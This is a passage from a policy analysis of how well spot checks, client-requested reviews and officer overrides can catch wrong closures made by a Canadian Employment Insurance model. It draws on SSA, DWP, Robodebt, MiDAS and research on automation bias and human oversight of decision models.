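GAO's 2016 report also gives two easily misread rates for the 2013 fiscal year. About 19% of full reviews ended benefits, compared with about 5% of all reviews, including mailers. These rates imply about 1.6 million reviews, about 1.2 million of which stopped at the mailer.

A mailer can't end benefits by itself, so every case that stops there counts as a continuation. The overall cessation rate would have been lower than the full-review rate even if SSA had assigned people to mailers at random. The gap alone is therefore not evidence that the models sent the right people for full review.

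The same problem would arise if Employment and Social Development Canada reported that few of its completed recalculations had changed a benefit. Cases the program closes on a prediction can't change a benefit, so they would lower the rate whether or not the predictions were right.

### The current rule

SSA's operating manual (SSA, 2026) describes the current process. Software decides about 80% of the mailers that reach it, using the answers and the information that SSA used to select the case. Staff review the rest, for instance when someone has attached medical evidence or reported earnings above a set amount. As a safeguard, SSA refers about 5% of returned mailers for a full medical review even though the answers may indicate that none is needed.

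According to the manual, putting off a review costs about $50 and a full medical decision costs $750 to $800. Five extra full reviews for every 100 mailers therefore cost about $4,000, while full reviews for all 100 people would cost at least $75,000. The random checks cost about a twentieth of what the mailers save.

If the EI program checked 5% of closures, officers would recalculate 4,250 of the 85,000 closures in the earlier example. They would find about 200 errors and could estimate that between about 4.1% and 5.3% of closures were wrong. SSA's manual gives the share of cases SSA checks but not the results.

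SSA doesn't treat postponing a review as a formal decision, so the beneficiary can't appeal it. This does little harm to a person whose payments continue, but it would be a serious gap in a program where a claimant whose case goes unreviewed may be owed money.

### When a full review misses the change

SSA also checks a sample of the decisions from its full reviews. In 2013 it put their accuracy at 97.2%, with an interval from 96.9% to 97.5%. That figure excludes mistakes about the date benefits should stop, which can change how much a person receives. GAO criticised the exclusion and found that SSA did not analyse which kinds of cases produced the most errors.

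Missing paperwork may be a bigger problem for anyone using these reviews to test the model. SSA generally can't end benefits without showing that the person has medically improved, so an examiner has to know how ill the person was before. In a survey for GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2003), 72% of the state agencies said missing or incomplete case information made it harder to tell whether someone had improved.

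This could make the model look better than it is. If a person has recovered but the old records are gone, the examiner may have to continue the benefit, and the model's prediction then counts as correct in the sample. An EI officer's task is easier in this respect because a corrected employment record contains definite figures. But an officer who doesn't ask for a missing document they need could make the same mistake.

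Full reviews for everyone in a group can also test human predictions. When someone joins one of the disability programs, state staff judge whether their condition is likely to improve. At the time of the 2003 report, SSA gave a full review to everyone staff expected to improve, even if newer information suggested that a mailer would be enough. The reviews found that about 94% of them had not improved.

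This result concerns people wrongly flagged. Most of the reviews changed nothing, but because of the label, SSA would not give these people vouchers for help with returning to work until it had finished their first review or they had been on benefits for three years. A study SSA commissioned described the choice of category and review date as "almost an afterthought" once staff had decided the claim.

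GAO recommended that SSA rely more on current information. GAO later recorded that SSA had kept its policy of full reviews for this group but introduced a new process for setting review dates.

### The Universal Credit advances model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, and new claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to flag advance requests that may be fraudulent. A member of staff reviews the flagged requests and decides whether to pay.

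Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, describes a fairness analysis, published by DWP in July 2025, that compared how often the model flagged people from different groups with how often staff then rejected the flagged requests. Claimants aged 35 and over were more likely to be flagged, although their flags were less likely to be correct. Non-UK nationals were also more likely to be flagged, but staff rejected their flagged requests about as often as those of UK nationals.

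In an invented example, the model flags 20 of 1,000 younger applicants, and staff reject ten of those 20 requests. It also flags 40 of 1,000 older applicants, and staff reject 12 of those 40. The flags are right half the time for younger people and 30% of the time for older people, so ten younger and 28 older applicants face a needless check.

The result for non-UK nationals is less reassuring than it sounds. If the model flagged 40 of 1,000 people in this group and staff rejected 20 of their requests, its flags would be as accurate as those for the younger applicants. But 20 honest people would face a check, twice as many as among the younger applicants. The rejection rates may also reflect automation bias, since staff may know that the model has flagged the request.

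DWP concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it and repeat the analysis. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, also reported some evidence of bias towards flagging older claimants. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP had fully measured, and it had limited data on the others. According to UKAuthority's summary of the audit, many claimants skip the optional questions about themselves, and DWP stores personal data separately from the systems it uses for analysis.

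All of these findings concern people wrongly flagged. There is much less evidence on missed fraud. Staff rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, which saved less than £5 million. DWP estimated the fraud remaining in advances in 2024–25 at between zero and £60 million, a range too wide to show whether the model misses a lot of fraud or very little.

A DWP spokesperson told Trendall's colleagues that the model was "three times better at identifying fraud risk", but the quoted statement doesn't include a baseline. If the baseline was picking requests at random, the model could still miss nearly all the fraud. A model that flagged 1% of requests, with three times the usual fraud rate among them, would catch 3% of fraudulent requests. To judge how many the model misses, DWP would need to check requests it had let through.

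### Risk Based Verification

English councils used Risk Based Verification to decide how much evidence to ask for when people claimed help with rent or local tax. DWP encouraged the idea in 2011, and councils could adopt it from April 2012. Commercial software put each claim in a low, medium or high risk group. People in the low group could show fewer documents or send copies, while those in the high group might face credit checks, recorded phone interviews or home visits.

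medConfidential's *Annex 2* (2020), by a privacy campaign group that opposes the system, cites one council's figures for how this worked. The software put 55% of claims in the low group, 25% in the medium group and 20% in the high group, and the council directed 75% of its checking at the high group. DWP required councils to set a baseline for measuring the system's effect but let them choose where it came from.

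Counting the fraud and error that such checks find can make a useless model look good. Suppose that 10% of claims in every risk group contain an error, so the groups don't predict error at all. The council finds 90% of the errors in the high-risk group because it checks those claims most thoroughly, 40% in the medium-risk group and 20% in the low-risk group. It will then report errors in 9% of high-risk claims, 4% of medium-risk claims and 2% of low-risk claims, a pattern that a good model could also produce. Giving a random sample from every group the same thorough check would show that their error rates are similar.

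medConfidential gives no results from random checks of low-risk claims, so its account can't show how many errors councils missed. The reasons it gives for abandoning the system concern the people who got extra checks, and the money. Harrow, a London borough, stopped using it after an equality assessment noted that people in supported and temporary housing normally landed in the medium or high group and so didn't benefit from lighter checks. medConfidential also reports that the system was failing councils' own tests of value for money.

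### An accuracy figure from within EI

The 99.6% accuracy published for the EI model that reads employers' comments is also hard to interpret. If 99.6% is the share of records the model handled correctly, it made about 1,900 mistakes in about 472,000 records in 2024–25.

The total doesn't separate misread comments that should have changed someone's claim from misread comments that were harmless. A model that treated every comment as harmless would get the same total if only four in a thousand mattered, so, like the recalculation model's 90%, the figure could come from a useless model. Reading a comment is also a different task from predicting the result of a recalculation, so the figure can't replace the missing wrong-closure rate.

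## Whether people ask for a review when their case was wrongly closed

A spot check can find a wrong closure without the client's help, but a client-triggered review begins only when the person affected gets in touch. The worker with the corrected record first has to learn whether anything was done about it and suspect that her benefit is wrong. She then has to contact Service Canada and make herself understood, and an officer has to recalculate her claim while the law still allows a change.

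The chances at each step multiply. If four in five people got through each of the five steps, only about 33% would get a corrected benefit. A single weak step can also limit the whole process. If only one person in ten has any reason to ask for a review, even an excellent call centre can't correct more than a tenth of the wrong closures.

The EI design makes some steps easier. If officers keep the department's English-language promise, a client doesn't have to give grounds or start a formal appeal, and someone who calls about something else could get a correction by chance. Chance corrections are most likely for people who claim EI often, such as seasonal workers, because they have more reasons to call than someone who claimed once and went back to steady work.

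### Learning that a review was closed

At impact level I, the Directive does not require the department to post a notice about the system. However, section 52 of the Government of Canada's *Employment Insurance Act* (2013) requires the Canada Employment Insurance Commission to calculate the amount and notify the person if it decides that they received too much or too little. The Commission is legally responsible for EI, and the department runs the program on its behalf.

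This duty doesn't help when the model is wrong. The worker gets a letter if an officer recalculates her claim and finds an underpayment. But if the program closes the review because the model predicts no change, nobody has decided that she was underpaid, so section 52 doesn't require a letter.

She could find the new record herself in My Service Canada Account, the government's online portal, which lets claimants view their electronic records of employment and many of their decision letters. But she would have to log in long after her benefits ended, notice that the insured earnings had changed, and know that this could affect her rate. In 2023–24, when the department processed 3.1 million claims, claimants opened decision letters in the portal 159,953 times, according to that year's edition of the Government of Canada's *Program administration and delivery*. This count includes repeat views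 and leaves out letters read on paper, so it is only a rough sign of how often people look.

She is unlikely to find out from the department's public list of automated tools either. Employment and Social Development Canada lists the current system there as "Employment Insurance Machine Learning Workload", and a client can't tell from that name that a model closes reviews.

The system cannot produce reasons or help generate a decision notice, so a detailed letter would be difficult. The department could still send a simple one saying that it has received new employment information, has not recalculated the claim, and will do so if the client asks. It would need a list of closed reviews, which its audit trail should provide, and a current address, which it may not have for someone who last claimed years ago.

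### Suspecting that the benefit is wrong

Even a client who knows about the new record may not realise that she lost money. By the department's figures, the median loss was $300 and the average was $900. If a claim lasted 30 weeks, those losses would come to $10 and $30 a week. She would have no obvious reason to think her payments were $10 too low unless she knew how Service Canada turned her insured earnings into a benefit rate.

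In the government's 2023–24 client survey, 68% of EI clients said information about the program was easy to understand, down from 73% a year earlier. The question covered the program as a whole, and checking an old benefit rate is probably harder than understanding the general information.

A client also takes a risk by asking, because a recalculation can lower the benefit. Under the Government of Canada's policy guidance for officers, *Digest of Benefit Entitlement Principles Chapter 17*, officers are generally not supposed to reopen a claim and create a debt if the claimant was overpaid through no fault of their own. The exceptions include a wrong benefit rate and an error on a record of employment that affects the rate. The worker could therefore ask for a review in good faith and end up owing money. Someone who can't tell whether the new figures help or hurt may prefer not to ask.

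Under the same guidance, officers should always reopen a claim when the claimant may be owed benefits. When the program closes an underpaid client's review, the client therefore misses a correction that the department's policy favours.

### Getting through to someone who can help

The telephone service works fairly well. The Government of Canada reports that in 2024–25, callers waited an average of 3.4 minutes to speak to a representative, and the call centre answered 87.5% of calls within ten minutes. But many callers never speak to anyone. The automated phone system resolved 8.3 million of the 14.7 million calls, and representatives answered 6.1 million.

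The automated phone system can give callers details about their file, but the department doesn't say whether using it counts as an inquiry that leads to a recalculation. If it doesn't count, a client could check her file without triggering the safeguard.

A conversation with a representative may not trigger a review either. Representatives resolved 94.1% of the calls they took without follow-up. They can make simple decisions, including some about how a claim is calculated, but they send harder cases to processing officers. Suppose the worker asks why her benefit was so low. The representative could accurately explain the rate on her file, and the call would count as resolved even though that rate was wrong. To help her, the representative would have to notice the later record and either recalculate the claim or send it to a processing officer.

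The call centre's quality checks may not catch wrongly closed reviews that callers don't mention. Evaluators listened to 17,059 interactions in 2024–25 and found that 82% had no errors with a significant effect. The representative gave adequate information in 95.7% of them. These are good results for the questions people asked, but the government doesn't report whether evaluators also look for closed reviews.

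Other clients have trouble reaching the service. The Government of Canada's 2022–23 *Program administration and delivery* reports that 40% of surveyed clients said they had faced a barrier. The share was 43% the following year, when 20% couldn't visit an office during business hours, 9% lacked internet access and 8% lacked a device. The government postponed its 2024–25 survey, partly because of the federal election.

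A client who met a barrier may still have got help, so these figures don't mean that 40% failed to make contact. On the other hand, the survey covered people who had recently received a first decision on a claim, so they were already dealing with Service Canada and expected an answer. People with an error in a claim from years ago have less reason to make contact, and the survey would include them only if they had claimed again.

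### How long the department can reopen a claim

Section 52 gives the Commission 36 months to reopen a claim. The Act calls this "reconsideration", but it differs from the formal reconsideration that a claimant requests because the Commission can start it on its own. According to the policy guidance, the 36 months run separately from each week of benefits, so the time limit passes for the earliest weeks of a claim first.

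The worker's benefits ended in February 2020, and the corrected record arrived about a year later, when an officer still had time to act. By the end of February 2023, the ordinary 36-month limit had passed for every week of her claim. Employment and Social Development Canada dates the first batch of completed claims to July 2023. By then, the limit had passed for any week of benefits before July 2020.

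The first model dealt with claims from before March 2020, so most of the weeks on those claims were probably past the time limit by July 2023. Some weren't, because a claim that began in early 2020 could run into 2021. The program may also have closed some reviews before July.

The time limit complicates the case against the closures. If officers could no longer change a claim, closing its review in 2023 did the client no further harm, because the time limit had already passed while the file sat in the backlog. The promise to recalculate if the client inquired would also have been worth little. But the department sent old claims to officers when the model predicted a change, which would have made little sense if officers couldn't change them. The department may have been relying on one of two other powers.

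The first is a longer limit of 72 months, which applies if the Commission believes that someone made a false or misleading statement in connection with the claim. The Government of Canada tells officers that a false statement can be an honest mistake and that they don't have to prove the claimant made it, so an employer's wrong figures might qualify. However, the guidance describes mistakes that result in the "real or possible payment of benefits", which fits an overpayment more naturally than an underpayment.

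The second power has no time limit. Section 111 of the *Employment Insurance Act* (2013) lets the Commission change a decision if someone presents new facts, or if it made the decision without knowing a material fact or based it on a mistake about one. A corrected record of insured earnings seems to fit the last ground, since the original rate was based on the wrong earnings.

The department reads this power more narrowly. The Government of Canada's *Digest of Benefit Entitlement Principles Chapter 17* (2014) says that reviews under section 111 happen only when someone disputes a decision and presents new facts in support. If officers follow this, they can't use section 111 to correct an old claim unless the client starts the process. A general question about the file may not be enough, because it doesn't dispute a decision.

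The guidance defines a new fact as either something that happened after the decision or something earlier that "could not have been discovered by a claimant acting diligently". The worker's true earnings predate the decision, so an officer could argue that she should have found the mistake by checking the original record against her pay slips. She could reply that the original decision was based on a mistake about a material fact, and that the Act has no diligence test for mistakes. The guidance lists both restrictions under new facts, so it is unclear whether they also apply to mistakes.

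These are the limits in early October 2026:

| Power to reopen a claim | Time limit | Weeks of benefits still open |
|---|---|---|
| Section 52, ordinary limit | 36 months | Since October 2023 |
| Section 52, after a false or misleading statement | 72 months | Since October 2020 |
| Section 111, for new facts or a mistake about a material fact | None | Any, if the conditions are met |

Only section 111 is left for nearly all benefits paid on claims from before March 2020. The limits matter for the continuing system too, because it also works on finished and dormant claims.

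A client can ask before the section 52 deadline and still be too late because, according to the guidance, the department has to decide to reopen the claim, make the new decision, calculate the amount and notify the client, all within the limit. If she calls when the limit for her earliest week of benefits is a month away and the recalculation takes three months, she loses the correction for about two months of benefits. Employment and Social Development Canada says it gives priority to active claims, so a finished claim may well have to wait.

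### Why 47.9% is not an error rate

The nearest published figures on people who challenge EI decisions come from formal reconsideration. Service Canada received about 70,000 requests in 2024–25 and reversed or changed 47.9% of the decisions it reviewed. That share has been between 45% and 53% in each of the last five years.

The reversal rate of nearly half applies only to contested EI decisions. It isn't the error rate for all EI decisions, because people who contest a decision aren't a random sample. They are more likely to act if they have lost a lot or can see a mistake. Suppose officers make 1,000 decisions and get 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. If 20 people with wrong decisions and 20 with correct ones ask for reconsideration, half of the contested decisions will change, and 30 people with wrong decisions won't have asked. The reversal rate would also be half if officers had got 300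 decisions wrong and the same numbers of people had asked.

Clients can submit new information with their request for a review, so the second officer may reverse a decision because the evidence has changed, not because the first officer made a mistake.

The most common requests also concern decisions unlike a closed recalculation. People contested decisions about quitting a job (22%), availability for work (13%), claims that Service Canada didn't establish (9%), the pandemic's EI Emergency Response Benefit (9%) and misconduct (7%). In most of these cases, the claimant knows about the decision because it stopped or prevented a payment. Disputes over the benefit rate may be among the remaining 40%, but the government doesn't list them separately.

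For the same reasons, client-triggered reviews wouldn't show how often the model wrongly closes cases. If officers found an error in 30% of the files that clients asked about, the error rate among all closures could still be 5%. A small number of inquiries wouldn't show that the model was accurate either, since people might not have noticed its mistakes.

Formal reconsideration is also slow. In 2024–25, Service Canada finished 25.3% of requests within 30 days, far below its 80% target and about half the previous year's result. The average request took 119 days. Complex cases about the Emergency Response Benefit caused much of the delay. Other requests took 52 days on average, which is a better guide for a dispute about an ordinary claim. A recalculation after an inquiry is a different process and may take more or less time.

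### When people didn't know they were owed money

Underpayments of Britain's State Pension are the closest match to a wrong closure, because many of the people affected didn't know they were due an increase. Under the older pension rules, a married woman with a small pension of her own could receive more when her husband reached pension age. From March 2008, DWP was supposed to make this increase automatically, but it often failed to. Widows and people over 80 could also qualify for increases.

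In *Investigation into underpayment of State Pension* (2021), the National Audit Office reported DWP's estimate that it had underpaid 134,000 pensioners by just over £1 billion, or nearly £8,000 each on average. Some errors dated back to 1985. They became public in 2020 after complaints from pensioners and reporting by the website This is Money and Steve Webb, a former pensions minister. DWP then began searching its records for other people it had underpaid.

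Individual complaints had led to corrections before that, but the National Audit Office found that DWP had no way to check whether the complaints had a common cause. An agency can therefore correct the file of everyone who asks and still miss a widespread error. To avoid this, the EI program would need to record which inquiries led to a changed benefit and whether the model had predicted no change.

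The pension case also shows how much money people can lose when they have to ask for what they are owed. If a woman's husband had reached pension age before March 2008, she had to claim the increase herself, and a late claim could usually be backdated by only 12 months, but a woman whose increase should have been automatic could receive all her arrears.

Pensioners had a better chance of noticing an error in their payments than many EI clients do, because they were still being paid and could compare their payments with a friend's. Former EI claimants no longer receive the payment that was wrong.

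### When people knew they had been accused

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system, MiDAS, that led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people of fraud. The agency demanded repayment and added penalties of up to four times the amount. When it later reviewed about 22,000 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement, it found 93% were wrong.

These people had much stronger reasons to object than someone missing $300, but many didn't receive the warning in time. The agency sent questionnaires and notices to online accounts that people had often stopped using when their benefits ended. Some learned of the accusation only when the agency took money from their wages or tax refunds. Lawsuits and outside scrutiny exposed the scale of the problem, and in 2022 the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. If the EI program put notices only in clients'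 online accounts, people with finished claims could easily miss them too.

Robodebt relied even more directly on the people affected to catch errors. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government compared the income people had reported with an average based on their annual tax records, and treated any difference as a debt unless the person could show otherwise. It raised unlawful debts of about A$1.8 billion against roughly 430,000 people.

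Australians could appeal to an independent tribunal whose members could understand the calculations. Yet *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) reports that this kind of review corrected only 0.05% of Robodebt errors, or one in 2,000. It adds that such reviews help only people with the resources or social connections to pursue them. Internal reviewers were short of time and often focused on basic matters, such as whether a person had a partner. Court challenges and a class action ended the scheme.

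The small number of corrections understates how many people objected, because some gave up, paid, or failed at an earlier stage. But it shows how little an available appeal can achieve when notices are hard to understand and people have to disprove the agency's calculation. *The Automated Welfare State* contrasts this with a Swedish student benefit, where case officers explained the figures and gave people an immediate chance to correct them.

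Robodebt and MiDAS wrongly demanded money from people, which gave them a reason to object but also put pressure on them to pay. A wrong EI closure involves no such demand, which makes it less harmful but also easier to miss.

### What a letter can change

Two American trials suggest that letters can get more people to act, though both concerned claiming a benefit rather than contesting a decision. In *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied 30,000 older people who probably qualified for food assistance but didn't receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those who received no special contact enrolled, compared with 11% of those told that they probably qualified and 18% of those who were also offered help applying.

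The wording of a notice also affects how many people respond. In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015), Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli worked with the US tax authority to write to 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit after a first notice. A simpler version of the notice raised the response rate from about 14% to 23%. Stating how much money people could receive raised it further.

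An EI letter would probably have a smaller effect. The food assistance letters told people that they were likely to gain, whereas a letter about a case predicted not to change would have to say that the department expected no change. Most closures are presumably correct, so most people who ignored the letter would be right to do so.

The department could write only to clients whose new record differs most from the old one, and show both sets of figures in the letter. A worker who saw that her employer had first reported $14,000 and later $17,000 could judge which was right. This would give her a reason to respond and spare officers many needless reviews. The second trial's results suggest that the letter should also be short and, where possible, state the amount at stake.

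Most people don't act even on a good letter. In the food assistance trial, 82% of people who received both information and an offer of help still hadn't enrolled after nine months. Those who did enroll had higher incomes and were less ill than people who enrolled without any contact. If EI clients behaved similarly, letters would lead to more corrected closures but would do less for the people who most needed the money.

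### What only the client knows

Client-triggered review still has an advantage over the other safeguards, because a client may know something that isn't in any government file. Suppose the worker had a second job and that employer never sent a record. The model and an officer doing a spot check would both lack those hours and earnings, so the officer could recalculate the claim correctly from the file and still confirm the wrong benefit. A worker who still has a pay slip from that job could find the mistake.

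Employers' mistakes affected an estimated $134.1 million in EI payments in 2024–25. Payment accuracy reviewers found these mistakes by checking with employers, a step that an ordinary recalculation may not include. Officers also deal with an average of 68,500 cases a year in which an employer's record is late or missing.

Some clients will also know that a correction is due because they asked for it. A worker who spots a mistake in her record of employment may persuade her employer to send a new one, then call Service Canada when her benefit doesn't change. There are no figures on how many corrected records workers ask for. If many do, more people know about their wrong closures than the lack of notice suggests.

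People with large losses may also be more likely to ask for a review. Suppose 100 clients are underpaid, 90 of them by $300 and ten by $6,300, as in the earlier illustration. If 5% of the first group and half of the second ask for a review, fewer than ten people will get a correction on average. But they will recover about 36% of the missing money, because most of it is owed to the ten people with large losses.

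This is a good reason to keep client-requested reviews even if few people ask for them. The reviews would be more useful to the department if representatives asked callers whether any job or pay was missing from their file, since a recalculation based on the same records could repeat the original mistake.

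## Whether officers correct the model, and what an override log proves

A spot check or an inquiry brings a closed case to an officer, but the benefit changes only if that officer disagrees with the model. People vary widely in how often they disagree with a model when it is wrong. Child-protection staff in Pennsylvania compensated for many faulty risk scores, while staff in Polish job centres changed the computer's choice in fewer than one case in 100. An override log could show how often EI officers disagree with the model but not, on its own, how often they are right.

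### What an officer needs in order to disagree

To correct the model, an officer needs the authority to change the result and enough time to work out a different one. They also need information that the model lacked or misread, because otherwise their correction is only a guess, and the model was trained on far more cases than they have seen. Disagreeing with the model must not put the officer at more risk than agreeing with it.

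Agencies can easily take for granted that operators have the authority to decide and appropriate ways to override the system. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025), lists both as assumptions.

An EI officer can recalculate a claim without the model but may still rely on its prediction. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when an officer spot-checks a wrong closure and confirms it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when an officer grants an increase because the model predicted one, although the records don't support it.

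*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* cites a 2012 review of 74 papers that found automation bias across many fields. People rely on a system more when several tasks compete for their attention or when its output is hard to verify, even if they don't much trust it. Having too little to do can also make them rely on it more. People check more carefully when missing a problem would have serious consequences.

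These findings aren't encouraging for EI. The work takes up to two years to learn, so some predictions must be hard to verify. An officer who thinks of a wrong closure as a $300 mistake also may not look very hard for one.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Some of the best field evidence comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff there decide whether to investigate calls about possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that scores each call from 1 to 20, using records such as the family's earlier contact with child welfare services and the courts. If a child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the system labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation. Staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

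The fault sometimes made the system read facts in a family's records as zero, which produced wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most were the same or close. The study covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 and excluded calls where staff had no choice, such as those the law required them to investigate.

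The model influenced which calls staff investigated. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but among calls that warranted the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Even so, staff compensated for many scores that were too low. When they saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated calls that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. The investigations mostly supported their judgement. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, and in 15% of the rest.

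Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with a mandatory label and 57% of those given the label by mistake. Some of these families may have needed a visit for other reasons, so 57% isn't an error rate. But below the highest scores, an overestimate made little difference to what staff did.

The "correct" score in this study was the one the model would have produced with the right data, so the results show that people can make up for data a model is missing. The study provides only indirect evidence, from what the investigations found, on the harder question of whether people can tell when a model with good data is wrong.

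Staff may not have noticed that the scores were faulty. They could have judged the call on what they heard and given the score limited weight. That would protect the child just as well, but a log of their decisions wouldn't have shown that anyone thought the model was broken.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Staff heard the call themselves and could open the original records, which were correct even when the model's inputs weren't. They had also learned the job before the model existed. The scores came without explanations, which may have kept staff from accepting a convenient summary instead of reading the records, although an explanation might also have exposed the fault. The researchers weren't sure that people hired after the model arrived would do as well.

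A full EI recalculation has most of these advantages, but a quick look at a file to see whether the closure seems reasonable has few. Officers also keep practising on the cases in the queue, so they won't necessarily lose the skill.

### Polish job centres

Poland introduced a scoring system for unemployed people in 2014. A computer used 24 pieces of information to put each person into one of three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. About 30% went into a group for people with serious difficulties, such as illness or addiction, and in practice job centres had little to offer them.

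Staff could reject the computer's choice, but early statistics suggest they did so in just under one case in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

Such a low rate does not show that staff thought the system worked, though an agency could easily read it that way. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said the system was useless in their daily work, and 80% thought it should change. After a Constitutional Court ruling, the government decided to end it by December 2019.

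*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff who were critical of the algorithm rarely overrode its results. Part of the reason is that staff also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. For example, they had to match a person's description of their main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 options. A clerk who knew which option led to the better group could choose it and get the result they wanted, which an override log would record as agreement.

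Practice also varied between offices. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many, the computer effectively made the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same system, found that policy, the organisation, staff's professionalism and the technology all affected how well staff could oversee it. A national override rate of 1% can therefore mask differences between offices where staff think carefully about each case and offices where nobody does.

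The Polish and Allegheny staff both had the formal power to disagree. Allegheny staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline a mandatory investigation, yet they declined about a third of them. Time and fear of blame seem to have mattered more than the formal procedure, though the two jobs differ in many other ways. Neither EI assessment describes how much time officers have for a spot check or what happens to an officer who wrongly overrides the model.

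### Judges who see risk scores

American judges have more authority than almost any benefits officer, and many see risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Officials expected the scores to reduce jailing considerably, but the studies De-Arteaga and colleagues review found either a smaller reduction than expected or none, largely because judges differed so much in how closely they followed the scores.

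Judges' corrections can also be lopsided. In Maryland, people preparing sentencing recommendations made mistakes that left some too lenient and others too harsh. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study which found that judges tended to discount the mistakenly harsh ones, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. EI officers might similarly correct underpayments more readily than overpayments, or the reverse, and a total count of overrides would not show this.

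Overrides can also make outcomes less fair. According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation and impose harsher conditions on black defendants than on similar white defendants. Part of the difference arose because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more. But individual judges also departed from the recommendation more often for black defendants with a moderate risk score than for similar white defendants. If a court counted these overrides as evidence of independent judgement, it would be relying on decisions that contributed to the racial disparity.

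### What experiments add

In field studies it is often hard to know which decisions were right, or what people would have done without the advice. Experiments can address both problems, but they make the task less realistic.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands between February 2020 and February 2021, with 2,854 participants in total. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* reports that participants played school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. They read a human resources officer's evaluation and saw a numerical prediction of each teacher's performance. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a person had.

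Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the person's. In the third experiment, the participants were civil servants, and they were less likely to follow the algorithm's. This experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to flag applicants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal probably made civil servants more wary.

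This is good news, but only about one part of automation bias. The experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert who gave the same number, so they would not detect a tendency to follow bad advice equally from both. Participants also had little experience of such systems. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that automation bias is better documented in fields such as aviation and health care, where people come to trust reliable automation by using it every day. An EI officer who has seen hundreds of correct predictions may resemble those users more than the participants.

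The second experiment found selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's term for following an algorithm more readily when its advice fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to rely on the lowest predicted score when the teacher who received it had a traditionally Moroccan name than when all the teachers had Dutch names. The participants weren't civil servants.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a larger test with professionals, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in the summer of 2023. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real participants who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals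 earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the two groups with advice which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

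The warning made little difference, because professionals followed both models equally often. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led professionals to discriminate against both women and Italians. The model's bias affected the result even though a person made the final choice.

Yet the professionals didn't follow either model very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was clearly better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and because they departed from it so often, they earned no more than the group without a model. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The professionals therefore rejected useful advice but still absorbed some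 of the model's bias. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

Training may help officers resist automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public in an experiment and found the military group less prone to this bias. Their training might explain the difference, but so might the kind of people who join. The paper also warns that reducing automation bias doesn't automatically reduce algorithm aversion. If EI managers only told officers to be more sceptical of the model, officers might make more wrong overrides as well as more right ones.

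De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosing a fault, whereas most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts of what people will do. A recalculation has a knowable answer, so if this pattern holds, EI officers are more likely to trust the model too much than too little. Their best protection against this is finishing the calculation, which shows them whether the prediction was wrong. Someone choosing a job applicant has no such check at the time.

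### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose that in each of two offices, officers see 1,000 cases, the model is wrong in 100 of them, and the officers override it 50 times. Assume overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a right one creates an error.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Right overrides | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong overrides, which add new errors | 10 | 40 |
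| Model errors that officers left alone | 60 | 90 |
| **Errors at the end** | **70** | **130** |

Office A removed 30 errors, while Office B would have done better to accept every prediction. The override rate is the same in both.

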